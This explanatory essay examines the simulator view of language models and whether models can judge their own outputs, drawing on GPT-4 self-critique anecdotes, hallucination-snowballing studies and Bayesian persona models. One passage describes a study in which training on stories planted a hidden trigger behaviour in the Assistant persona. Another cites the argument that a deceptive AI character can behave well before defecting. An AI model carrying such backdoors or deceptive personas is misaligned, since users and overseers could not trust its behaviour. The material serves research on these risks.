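# The simulator view of language models and whether models can recognise properties of their own outputs

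## The simulator view and the puzzle of self-critique

The simulator view treats a large language model as a rule for continuing text. On this view, the speakers in the text, including the helpful assistant that chatbot users talk to, are characters that the rule produces. The pseudonymous writer janus set out the view in a September 2022 essay, and academic researchers have since taken it up.

Self-critique is a puzzle for the simulator view. A chatbot asked for a poem without rhymes may write one that rhymes, then correctly say, when asked, that the poem did not meet the request. This raises the questions of why it wrote the rhymes if it could recognise them, and who is judging the poem if the poet was only a character. Some people answer that a critique is just more predicted text and needs no special explanation. Others think the word "simulator" misdescribes the model and so creates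 the puzzle. Others point to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which may teach it to recognise when it is the one speaking. Still others think a model can access its own internal states, which readers of the text cannot see.

### Prediction, sampling and post-training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, called the context, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. These probabilities make up the model's conditional distribution. A sampling procedure draws one token from the distribution and adds it to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats for every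 token in the reply. The procedure has no way to remove a token, so a badly chosen word stays in the context for every later prediction.

Suppose a line of verse ends in "sky", and at the end of the next line the model gives "sigh" a probability of 0.6, "wait" 0.3 and "ache" 0.1. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, "sigh". Ordinary sampling picks it six times in ten. A setting called temperature, t, moves between the two by raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results to sum to one. At t = 0.5 the three words get about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so "ache" is picked more often.

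Developers first train the network on a vast body of text, most of it written by people. At each position, the training procedure penalises the network by its surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A token given a probability of 0.6 produces a penalty of 0.74 bits, and one given 0.1 produces 3.3 bits. The entropy of a model's distribution is the average surprise at the next token under that distribution, about 1.3 bits in the example, and low entropy means a confident prediction. The penalty rewards realistic predictions whether or not the text is true or well made, so if the text contains a schoolchild's botched long division, the network minimises its penalty by predicting the mistakes.

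This first stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which adjusts the network further using example dialogues, people's ratings of its answers, or automatic rewards for success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used. Much of that computation goes into intermediate steps that a "reasoning system" writes before its final answer. In these steps, the system can draft, check and correct its answer. The puzzle remains, because the draft is also text that the model wrote and then judged.

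To support conversation, the software around the model puts the user's messages and the model's replies into a single context, with a cue before each turn showing whose it is. The model then continues this growing document, though the user sees an exchange between two parties.

### The model as rule, the speakers as characters

Before 2022, people who thought about future AI tended to sort it into agents (which pursue goals), genies (which carry out orders) and oracles (which answer questions). Janus argued that language models were none of these. The blog Astral Codex Ten, retelling the argument, compares a base model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how situations unfold without having a goal such as making apples fall, and the model likewise determines how texts unfold. One user asked such a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer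 the same question and got a good one. The first prompt had led the model to produce a text in which somebody answers badly.

Janus compared language models to the laws of physics to separate the model from the speakers it produces, since people often call both "the AI". When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, even though the laws of physics govern how the student's pen moves. Similarly, a model that produces a confused speaker under one prompt may produce a competent one under another, so a single bad answer is evidence about the speaker that prompt produced and only weak evidence about what the model could do.

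Shanahan and colleagues gave the idea a more exact form. They define the simulator as the base model together with the sampling procedure and an interface such as a chat window. A character (or "simulacrum", the term they take from janus) exists only when the simulator runs. At the start of a conversation many characters fit the text, and the simulator maintains a range of candidates that narrows as the text grows, so the performance is closer to improvised theatre than to a scripted play. Beliefs and intentions, if we can speak of them at all, belong to the characters. For example, if a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions, Shanahan and colleagues describe it as playing someone well informed in 2018. They deny that the model has a truer self behind its characters, and describe it as "role-play all the way down".

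Their paper is about base models, however, and they add that after reinforcement learning the distinction between simulator and characters "may start to break down". Astral Codex Ten disagrees. It argues that if human raters punish the model for producing bad characters, the model starts to produce good ones, and eventually only one, the Assistant, whose statements about itself are as much in character as anything Darth Vader would say. A system rewarded for saying that it is a machine-learning model will say so. That statement is true, but the same kind of reward would have produced a false one just as well. If this argument is right, an apology from the Assistant is weak evidence that anything in the system has noticed a fault.

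*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) builds on a version of the hypothesis that Marks and colleagues published the same year as the persona selection model. On this view, the first stage of training teaches a model to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and post-training selects one of these, the Assistant, and refines it. For *Story Imprinting*, the researchers trained a model further on third-person stories about human characters, with no direct information about the Assistant. The stories contained odd regularities, such as friendly and helpful characters talking about crows when something triggers them, and the Assistant picked these up. This is what one would expect if the Assistant is one more character that the model has learnt to write. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as whatever stays the same across all the documents of one speaker, such as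 traits, values and style. Inferring a speaker's persona helps predict their next sentence, so learning personas is useful to a model trained to predict text. On this hypothesis, the Assistant is a composite of many speakers and may inherit values from them that its developers never chose.

### Three exchanges with GPT-4

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the AI researcher Eric Jang tried giving the model a task and then asking it whether its answer met the assignment.

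Jang first asked GPT-4 for a poem that does not rhyme and told it to think carefully about the assignment. It wrote five stanzas in rhyming couplets, pairing "sky" with "sigh" and "line" with "divine". Asked whether the poem met the assignment, it apologised, said that the poem did rhyme, and wrote another. The new poem was better, though it still rhymed "embrace" with "space" and "speaks" with "seeks". Jang put the same two requests to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and to Claude, Anthropic's model. Both wrote rhyming poems and defended them. GPT-3.5 said that its poem, which began by rhyming "hill" with "still", had no rhyme scheme. Claude listed the absence of rhyming words among the merits of its poem, which began by rhyming "rhyme" with "time".

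The second task was a variant of an old puzzle in which a traveller must take a cabbage, a goat and a lion across a river in a boat that holds the traveller and one item. In this version, the lion can't be left alone with either the cabbage or the goat. The traveller must therefore take the lion first, since the goat and the cabbage can be left together. GPT-4 took the goat first, as the classic puzzle requires, and left the lion with the cabbage. When Jang asked whether the solution met the assignment, and why, the model apologised, wrote that it had mistaken the problem for the classic one, and restated the two prohibitions correctly. It then gave what it called the correct solution, which again began with the goat, and claimed that all the constraints were satisfied.

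In the last exchange, GPT-4 chose two five-digit numbers, 53,467 and 76,935, and gave their product as 4,114,576,045. The true product is 4,113,483,645, so this answer was too high by 1,092,400. When asked whether its answer was correct, GPT-4 said no and offered 4,112,858,045, which is too low by 625,600.

Jang presented these as anecdotes that needed proper measurement, and guessed that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. The examples include only one reply per prompt, so they give no failure rates, and newer models have since replaced all three systems. GPT-4 may also have apologised whenever a user sounded doubtful, without critiquing its own output. Jang tested for this by having it multiply numbers between 1 and 20 and then asking the same question, and it stood by its correct answers. This control is sensible but limited, because a model that assumed every long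 multiplication was probably wrong, without examining the digits, would also have passed. The admission about the poem is harder to explain without self-critique, because the rhymes were in the text and GPT-4 said what was wrong with them.

### The argument

The simulator view and the exchange about the poem together lead to a false conclusion, so at least one step in the argument must be wrong. Each of the four answers is an objection to a different step.

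1. A language model writes by continuing its context, and it does this by producing a speaker who fits the text so far. (Those who reject the word "simulator" accept that the model continues the text. They deny that this amounts to playing a speaker with that speaker's limits.)
2. What counts as fitting comes from the human writing that the model learnt to predict. (Those who put the weight on post-training say that this holds for the base model only, and that later training has changed how the model treats the Assistant's turns.)
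3. When the user asks for a verdict, the model has only the context to go on, and the context shows a speaker who took on a task, failed at it and passed over the failure in silence. (Those who believe in access to internal states reply that the model computes a good deal that never appears in the text.)
4. The likeliest continuation of such a text is a speaker who does not notice the failure. (Those who regard a critique as one more prediction deny this.)
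5. So the model will not notice. But GPT-4 did.

Step 4 is the least obvious, and the reasoning behind it can be shown with an example. Suppose the model is unsure which of two poets it is writing. Before the poem, it gives a probability of 0.9 to a careful poet, who breaks an instruction not to rhyme 5 per cent of the time, and 0.1 to a careless one, who breaks it 80 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the evidence and rescales. After one rhyming poem, the probability of the careless poet rises from 0.1 to 0.64, and after a second it rises to 0.97. A model that reasoned this way would write the next turn mostly in the careless poet's voice.

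The essayist Cleo Nardo used a toy model to illustrate an extreme version of this idea. Text is either typical or unusual. After typical text, the next piece is unusual with probability 0.01, and after unusual text it is always unusual. The chance that the text is still typical after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 per cent at 100 steps and under 1 per cent at 500. Nardo was thinking of well-behaved and badly behaved AI characters. A deceptive character can act well for a while, so good behaviour never rules it out, but one piece of bad behaviour permanently rules out the good character. Errors fit this pattern less neatly, because careful people also make them and are rather likely to admit them when asked.

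Experiments can measure how much a model's errors lead to further errors. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) expected a model trained to imitate text to follow false statements with more false statements, but found most of the models they tested robust. *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected* describes a test on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early ChatGPT model. The experimenter wrote up to ten wrong answers into the context as though the model had given them, to questions as easy as whether apples are red or blue, and then asked a new question. He ran the test 100 times for each number of wrong answers and each of ten wordings of the instructions. Under most wordings, the error rate passed 10 per cent only after at least three wrong answers, and each further wrong answer added about seven percentage points. After ten, the error rate was above 60 per cent under every wording. When the instructions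 told the model to match the accuracy of its earlier answers, the rate passed 90 per cent after far fewer wrong answers.

The companion post, *I was wrong simulator theory is real*, describes a mistake that may be as informative as the result. In the first run, the experimenter accidentally labelled the wrong answers "system", the role for a developer's instructions, instead of "assistant", and the data seemed to count against the simulator view. After he corrected the label, the false statements pushed the model towards error far more when they appeared in its own turns than when they appeared in someone else's. Commenters objected that the model had been through heavy post-training and that several theories predict this pattern, and the experimenter agreed that his title overclaimed.

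The curve matters more to the puzzle than the title does. Under neutral instructions, a single failure in the context hardly affected this model, and Jang's context held only one failure when he asked his question. So step 4 is too strong as stated, at least for post-trained models. But this result only loosely matches Jang's case, because answering a new question about apples is a different task from judging the last answer.

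Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, come closer to it, and their results support both sides. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that a model cannot reliably answer in a single step: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with Yes or No and then justified the answer. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime, because 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is 9,685, and 9,677 is prime.) The researchers then asked the same model about the false claim alone in a new session, for example whether 13 divides the number. ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. The conference version (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) added Meta's LLaMA2-70B-chat,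 which recognised 94 per cent.

Inside the conversation, the models behaved as step 4 would lead us to expect. The first word committed the speaker to an answer, and the rest of the reply stayed consistent with it, even when that meant making claims that the same model rejected elsewhere. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering greatly reduced the errors, although when GPT-4 still went wrong, it nearly always supported the wrong answer with claims that it could separately refute. In this test, Zhang and colleagues asked for a verdict in a fresh session, not in the conversation that contained the error. A fresh session shows that the model has the knowledge, but it removes from the context the speaker who made the error, and the puzzle is about that speaker.

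If a model can recognise its own mistake, why did it make it? Part of the answer may be that the information comes too late. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) studied a model whose training on grade-school mathematics included only correct solutions. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal state (the numbers it computes while processing the text), to predict whether a quantity could be worked out at that point in the solution. Over all quantities, the probe was right 99 per cent of the time. When the model began a mistaken step by naming a quantity it could not yet compute, the probe detected the problem in about 60 per cent of cases, immediately after the name was complete. In those cases, the network contained information that something was wrong. The model could no longer withdraw the name, but it could use that information when later judging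 the solution. In the other 40 per cent, the model may not have had the information at all.

### Four abilities under one name

Saying that a model "recognises its own output" can mean any of four things, and much disagreement comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The first ability is judging a property of a text the model itself wrote, such as whether a poem rhymes, a route is legal or a sum is right. This is self-critique in the narrow sense. It requires no more of the model than of any other reader of the text, and Jang's examples show at most this ability.

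Recognising whether a text is one's own or someone else's is a separate skill. GPT-4 didn't need it to write "the poem I provided", because the chat format had marked the poem as the Assistant's turn. A proper test has to remove those markers. The essay *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* gives a reason to expect the skill to grow, though it labels that part speculative. As more of what models write returns to them as input, a system that has to explain where its input comes from would benefit from a concept of itself as one of the causes of that input.

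A model may also report what it had intended, or why it went wrong. GPT-4 attributed its river-crossing error to mistaking the puzzle for the classic one, and its wrong product to an internal mistake in its calculations. Such a report is accurate only if it matches something that happened when the model wrote the answer, and sometimes there may be nothing to match. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object need not choose one. It answers each question in a way that fits its earlier answers, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates the final reply, the object may be different. The object it names was not chosen at the start, unless the system had written it down in hidden notes.

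In other cases the model does have an internal state it could report. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures where a model's own distribution is heading among a small set of possible answers. The researchers found models that had settled on an answer before stating it. Some of those answers were wrong, so the measure tracks the model's preference rather than whether the answer is correct. It also works best in hindsight. In some conditions, trying to detect the commitment during generation did little better than chance, because an early lead for one answer could flip later. A model can therefore have a kind of intention before it produces the words, but whether its later account draws on that state or is a plausible story made up afterwards is a separate question.

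The last ability is predicting what one would write, before there is any text to inspect. For example, an experimenter describes a prompt, asks the model whether its answer would be an odd or an even number, then gives it the prompt and compares the answer with the prediction. A good score doesn't by itself show that the model has special knowledge of itself, since an outsider who had studied enough of its past answers might predict the next one equally well.

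## The view that a critique is one more prediction

The simplest answer to the puzzle rejects step 4, the claim that a speaker who has failed at a task will probably not notice. By the time the user asks for a verdict, the whole poem is in the context, and the poem rhymes. Readers asked for the same verdict on a rhyming poem mostly answer that it rhymes. A model that has learnt to predict what people write when they mark, edit and review will therefore give that answer a high probability. It doesn't need to remember writing the poem or to have changed its mind.

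*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives another example of a model writing a mistake and then correcting it. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story said that Pat was a physicist, the model continued that Pat expects the two to fall at the same rate. When the story said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model continued that Pat expects the ball to land first, then added that this is incorrect and explained why. This isn't puzzling, because the narrator is correcting Pat. On the view that a critique is one more prediction, Jang's exchange about the poem works in the same way, except that the Assistant makes both the mistake and the correction.

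### Writing and judging

The model writes by sampling from P(poem | request) and judges by sampling from P(verdict | request, poem, question). One network computes both, but they are different distributions. A rhyming poem can be probable under the first while "it rhymes" is probable under the second.

Zhang and colleagues found a clear example of this. They asked GPT-4 whether a senator from New Hampshire had ever attended the University of Pennsylvania, and it said yes and named John P. Hale. When they asked separately whether Hale had attended that university, it said no, he went to Bowdoin. The two answers are contradictory if they are read as expressing a single belief, but each continued a different text. The first came after the model had already written "Yes" and needed a name to support it, while the second came after a plain question about Hale.

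Rhyme is a clear example, because the model needs the same knowledge to write a rhyme and to recognise one. A network can give "sigh" a high probability after a line ending in "sky" only if it has learnt which words rhyme. That knowledge made "sigh" more probable while the model was writing the poem, since so much verse rhymes, and it made "the poem did rhyme" more probable after the question.

A model can fail to follow an instruction not to rhyme and still be good at recognising rhymes when it reads. An obvious objection is that a person who knows that "sigh" rhymes with "sky", and has promised not to rhyme, doesn't write "sigh". That is a fair criticism of the poem, but it doesn't apply to the critique. The request was in the context throughout and should have made rhyming words less likely, but for GPT-4 in March 2023 it evidently didn't do so enough to outweigh the tendency of poems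 to rhyme.

### A mixture of characters

The question "If it could tell, why did it write the rhymes?" assumes that the model has a single set of beliefs. Andreas built a toy case in which that assumption is false. He imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of author: some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author. He trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long, without labelling the authors. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 per cent were consistent with the first kind of author, 33 per cent with the second, and 36 per cent with only the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. The network's articles were not coherent as a whole, although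 many were coherent individually. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on text by people who disagree to have beliefs of its own as a whole, only to model the beliefs of particular speakers.

The general form of this idea is a mixture. Let s stand for a character. Then

P(next words | context) = Σₛ P(s | context) × P(next words | context, s),

where the weight on each character follows Bayes' rule:

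P(s | context) ∝ P(s) × P(context | s).

The model's prediction is an average of what each character would write next, with more weight on characters who would be more likely to produce the text so far. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed the underlying mechanism in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Documents keep to one topic and style over long stretches, so a network that predicts them well has to infer the hidden concept that the whole document shares. *PICLe* (2024) applies the same mathematics to personas, and selects prompt examples by how strongly they favour the target persona.

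Now take the careful and the careless writer again, with a new set of invented numbers. Before any poem exists, the model gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The careful writer produces a failed poem with probability 0.1, and the careless one with probability 0.8. After a failed poem, the careful writer's share is

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 0.23.

Suppose also that when someone asks about a failed poem, the careful writer admits the failure 90 per cent of the time and the careless writer 30 per cent. The chance of an admission is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 at the starting weights and about 0.44 at the updated weights. So the update makes the puzzle harder, because the failure itself lowers the chance that the next speaker will admit it.

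The question is also part of the context, so the model updates on it too. People ask "did the poem meet the assignment?" in lessons and editing sessions, where the writer usually takes a second look. If the question is three times as common in texts with a careful writer, the odds on the careful writer rise from 0.07 : 0.24 to 0.21 : 0.24, which is a weight of 0.47, and the chance of an admission rises to 0.58. A different wording can also change who speaks next. If the user writes "Now mark this poem as a strict examiner would", the next speaker is an examiner who did not write the poem, so the failed poem is no evidence against the examiner.

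The example's conclusion also depends mostly on an unstated assumption that bad writers are bad at admitting things. If candour is unrelated to skill at verse, a candid bad poet and a defensive bad poet are equally likely to produce the failed poem, so seeing it doesn't change the share of candid speakers. The update leads the model to predict another bad poem but not to predict a denial. Human writing probably falls somewhere between the two cases. Plenty of people fail at a task and say so when asked, so step 4 is weaker than the first calculation suggests.

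The starting weights also matter. If the model starts with a weight of 0.99 on the careful writer, one failed poem lowers it only to about 0.93. This fits the experiment in which a single wrong answer in the context hardly affected gpt-3.5-turbo.

There is some evidence that real models update in roughly this way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, with up to 128 questions and answers in which the Assistant took on a persona that such models usually avoid, for example a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same persona, and predicted this from the sum of the logarithm of the persona's prior odds and the evidence from the examples. On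 data that the fit had not used, predictions and measurements correlated at 0.98, averaged over five personas. The held-out cases differed in how strongly the researchers had also steered the model's internal state, so the correlation covers that effect too.

In a departure from the textbook rule, each additional example counted for less than the one before, with N examples carrying the weight of N raised to some power below one. If the power were one half, sixteen examples would count for only four times as much as one. A model that updates this way moves towards the bad character more slowly than plain Bayes predicts.

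The test involved only two alternatives at a time, fitted averages over many prompts, and did not require any persona to judge anything. It also measured only behaviour, and a network can act as if it were weighing characters without containing anything like a list of them. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises another possibility, that a model picks the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. In the poem example, such a model would answer entirely as the careless writer, admitting the failure 30 per cent of the time, until the question favoured the careful writer by a factor of about 3.4. It would then switch to the careful writer's 90 per cent, so a small change of wording could greatly change the verdict.

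The formula alone also excludes nothing, because any distribution over text can be split into characters in many ways, including trivially, by treating the whole model as one character. It becomes testable only when someone says beforehand who the characters are and how they behave, as Bigelow and colleagues did when they chose their personas.

### Why checking can be easier than writing

Suppose a poem has ten pairs of lines that could rhyme, and it succeeds only if none of them do. If each pair independently avoids rhyming with probability 0.85, the poem succeeds with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent. The writer can't go back and change a line that turns out to rhyme.

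A checker has the whole poem and needs to find only one rhyme. Even if it misses three rhymes in ten, it catches about 83 per cent of failed poems, because they often contain more than one rhyme. But if it also wrongly detects a rhyme in 2 per cent of unrhymed pairs, it will reject 18 per cent of good poems, because each has ten pairs to check. The checker's advantage becomes practical when it is used to pick out a good poem from several attempts. A writer who succeeds 20 per cent of the time has a 0.89 probability of producing at least one good poem in ten separate attempts.

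Independent slips do not explain GPT-4's first poem. All ten of its couplets rhymed, which would happen about six times in a billion if each had an independent 0.15 chance of rhyming. The mixture describes the poem better, with two kinds of poem in place of two kinds of writer. Suppose free verse has a weight of 0.85 and its pairs of lines rhyme by accident 2 per cent of the time, while rhymed verse has a weight of 0.15 and its pairs rhyme 98 per cent of the time. One rhyming couplet then raises the weight on rhymed verse to about 0.90, and a second raises it above 0.99. After an early slip into rhyme, the model therefore continues the poem as rhymed verse. The second poem, with a few rhymes scattered among unrhymed lines, looks more like independent slips.

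Jang compared the gap between writing and checking to the class of problems called NP, whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, even when nobody knows a quick way to find one. For example, filling in a very large Sudoku grid may take a long search, but checking a full grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes.

The comparison with NP is suggestive, but it does not explain GPT-4's failure with the poem. NP concerns how the computation a problem requires grows with its size, for a program that must always get the right answer. By that standard, a poem without rhymes is easy to write, because the line endings can come from a list of words that don't rhyme with each other. GPT-4 failed because of what it was likely to write, not because the task required a long search. Many judgments that users want, such as whether a poem is good, also have no quick test. GPT-4's check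 sometimes failed even where a quick test existed, as when it passed its second wrong plan in the river-crossing exchange.

Multiplication is a better fit, because there is a test for wrong answers that takes much less work than the calculation. In the old method of casting out nines, the digits of each number are added repeatedly until a single digit is left. For 53,467 this gives 7, and for 76,935 it gives 3. Their product, 21, gives 3, so the digits of the right answer must also reduce to 3. The digits of GPT-4's first answer reduce to 1 and those of its second to 2, so both are wrong. About one in nine random wrong answers would pass the test, and the test does not produce the right answer. A system that used a similar test would do what GPT-4 did when it correctly rejected a product and then failed to find the right one. The transcript does not show whether GPT-4 used any such test.

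The gap can also come from the limits of a single step. GPT-4 got only 16.6 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' yes-or-no questions right, yet it later recognised most of the false claims it had used to defend its wrong answers. The claims were narrower than the questions, which makes the comparison uneven but also explains the gap. Because the model answered before it reasoned, it had to determine in one pass through the network whether any series of flights joined two cities. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model of this type can't do that for large enough cases, because the problem has to be worked through in sequence. Checking whether one particular flight is on the list takes a single lookup. They suggest that beam search might help, because it keeps several partial answers and drops those that become improbable, which gives the model a limited way to abandon a bad start. They couldn't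 test it because OpenAI's interface didn't offer it.

There is also a theorem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that producing valid text is in a certain sense harder than recognising it. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and turn the language model into a checker that accepts a text when the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|. They test this checker on a half-and-half mixture of valid texts from the training distribution and errors drawn evenly from E. Then

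rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in checking − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is a measure of miscalibration that they argue is small after the first stage of training. If both subtracted terms are negligible, a model that writes errors 30 per cent of the time misjudges at most about 15 per cent of the test cases.

This result does not prove that models can critique themselves, because two of its conditions do not always hold. First, the term |V|/|E| is small only when errors vastly outnumber valid answers. This is true of birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and of products, but there are so many poems without rhymes that the inequality may be uninformative for them. Second, the test errors come evenly from the whole set E, while a model that reviews its own work sees the errors it was most likely to make. GPT-4's first product matched the true one in its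 first three digits and its last two, which makes it much harder to spot than a random number. The theorem's checker is particularly bad at catching such errors, since it accepts any answer to which the model assigns a high probability, and that includes the model's typical mistakes. Asking the model for a verdict in words is a different test, which the theorem does not cover.

### What "the model can" means

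If the speakers in a text are characters, claims about what a model can do need rewording. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, proposes that "Large language models can do X" means that someone has found a character, based on the model, that can do X, and that "Large language models cannot do X" means only that nobody has found one yet. On this reading, GPT-4's admission established that GPT-4 can produce a speaker able to notice rhymes. GPT-3.5's defence of its rhyming poem established only that one speaker, under one prompt, did not notice them or did not say so.

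Shanahan and colleagues make a related remark, that a simulator's abilities amount to at least the sum of its characters' abilities. "Sum" is loose, but the idea is that the simulator can do whatever any of its characters can do. One network can produce both a poet who can't stop rhyming and a critic who hears every rhyme, just as a novelist can write a tone-deaf singer and a music critic in the same chapter. On this view, the speaker who judges an output is whichever one the context makes probable at that turn, and the ability to judge belongs to the network that produces the speaker.

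However, a character doesn't benefit from an ability that only the simulator has. A model writing as a poet doesn't use its ability to judge poems as a critic until something in the text prompts it to, such as a user's question or a habit of checking drafts in hidden notes. So the view can explain why asking a model to check its work helps even when the model already had everything it needed to avoid the mistake.

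Milička's translation also has a drawback, because if "cannot" only ever means "not found yet", no experiment can refute the claim that a model has some ability. Milička partly addresses this by separating the characters from what he calls the substrate, meaning the hardware, the network, the way the software cuts text into tokens, and the training data. Some limits belong to the substrate, and every character inherits them. He gives the example of counting letters or syllables, which is hard for a model that receives text as tokens rather than letters. When a weakness persists under every prompt and has a cause of this kind, it is reasonable to say "the model cannot".

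### What the view predicts

If a critique is only a prediction from the text, a model should judge other writers' texts as accurately as its own. An experimenter can test this with different texts of equal difficulty, some by the model and some by other writers, all labelled identically. Copying GPT-4's rhyming poem into the Assistant's turn of a new conversation and comparing the verdicts would not test it. A network of this kind computes its internal states from the tokens in front of it, so the same tokens, with the same hidden notes or none, give the same probabilities whoever put them there. Every view has to accept that result, so it can't distinguish between them.

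Two complications make this hard to test. First, a model's mistakes partly reflect what it has got wrong about the world, which will also affect its check. If a model connected Hale with Pennsylvania under every prompt, it would write the error and then approve it. It would also approve the same error in a stranger's essay, so the experimenter has to match the kinds of mistake as well as their number. Second, people tend to defend their own work and find fault with other people's, and a model that learnt from them may be more lenient towards a poem in the Assistant's turn than towards the same poem in the user's. The view can explain that difference, because the label is part of the text. It could not easily explain an advantage in checking the model's own writing that remained after the experimenter had removed the labels and matched the difficulty.

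The view also holds that a model can critique its own text just by reading it, with no further access to its internal states. An equally capable model that received only the transcript should judge the poem just as accurately. The same goes for explanations. Anyone who knows the classic river-crossing puzzle could have guessed GPT-4's account of its mistake from the transcript. It would count against the view if a model reliably reported something about how it had produced a text, such as a word it had considered and dropped, that an equally good reader could not work out from the transcript.

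Finally, the verdict should shift with the wording of the question, because the wording is evidence about who is speaking. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* applies this to prompts that flatter the character who answers. Describing a character as smart and honest helps, because people described that way do tend to give correct answers. Describing her as having an IQ of 9,000 may make the answers worse, since such descriptions come mostly from bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help, because that sentence is also part of the text and the model may continue it as fiction. Nardo argues this from the theory and reports no measurements. If the argument is right, telling a model that it is an infallible judge of verse could produce worse verdicts than simply asking it to mark the poem.

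A test of this has to ask about successful, unrhymed poems as well as failed, rhyming ones. Suppose a doubtful wording ("Are you sure that doesn't rhyme?") draws an admission for 90 per cent of rhyming poems and 60 per cent of unrhymed ones, while a neutral wording draws one for 70 per cent and 5 per cent. The doubtful wording catches more failures, so an experimenter who looked only at rhyming poems would prefer it. But the answers it draws are a much poorer guide to whether a poem rhymes, because it mostly brings out a speaker who apologises.

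Most theories of language models predict some effect of wording, so finding one only weakly supports this view. The mixture can also explain GPT-4's admission and GPT-3.5's defence equally well after the fact, by putting the weight on a careful reader in one case and a proud poet in the other. A stricter test, following the method of Bigelow and colleagues, would estimate the weights from a model's verdicts under some wordings and numbers of earlier failures, then predict its verdicts under others.

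## The view that "simulator" misdescribes a language model

The mixture formula keeps the characters and changes only their weights. Some writers object earlier, at step 1 of the argument. They deny that continuing a text means producing a speaker whose limits also limit the text.

People raised this objection to Janus's essay early on. A writer arguing that language models lack moral status claimed never to have seen anyone disagree with the essay, and violet hour, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed several people who had. Habryka had written that "the core thesis is wrong". Turner agreed that the essay exposed a huge gap in earlier speculation about AI, but thought that the talk of "simulating stuff" often gives "a false sense of understanding".

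### Prediction without a simulation

A simulation, in the ordinary sense, steps a process through time. A program that simulates the solar system stores each planet's position and velocity, uses the law of gravity to calculate where the planet will be a moment later, and repeats. Training a language model doesn't require this. The training penalty depends only on the probability the network gives to the next token, so the network can use any computation that produces a good probability. It can learn that "Nairobi" follows "the capital of Kenya is" without representing a person who says so.

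A perfect simulation of the Earth and everyone who writes on it would achieve the lowest possible penalty. But it would take enormous computation, and nobody thinks GPT-4 contained one.

Some work assumes something close to the literal reading of "simulator". *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Luke Marks, 2024) builds a mathematical model on the assumption that training for prediction produces entities that "internally represent possible configurations of real-world systems". A network's text alone can't confirm this assumption, because a network that reached the same probabilities in another way would produce the same text.

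Defenders of the simulator view reply that this overstates their claim. Weather forecasting illustrates the difference. Conventional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into many cells and calculate how the air in each affects its neighbours. GraphCast, a system from Google DeepMind, learnt from past weather how the weather tends to develop, and it forecasts with far less computation. On the defenders' reading, a language model resembles GraphCast. It has learnt how texts develop, and the state it updates is the text itself. janus may be partly to blame for the confusion. The commenter LawrenceC counted 47 uses of the word "physics" in the essay, and only the first few make clear that it is a metaphor.

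This reply makes the view safer but also weaker. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (ryan_greenblatt, 2023) objects partly that "simulation" suggests a single course of events. In physics, the present state of a system is enough to predict what comes next, so the past can be ignored. ryan_greenblatt adds in the comments that a state consisting of the entire text has no such interesting structure. That state contains the whole past, so using it does not leave any of the past out.

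His main example is a news story that opens with John McCain being seen bartending at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, he estimated that code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, gave about a 90 per cent probability that the story came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. After many more words, the model might put all its probability on The Onion but still spread it across the paper's writers. Its prediction would then average over those writers, so it would not be simulating any one of them.

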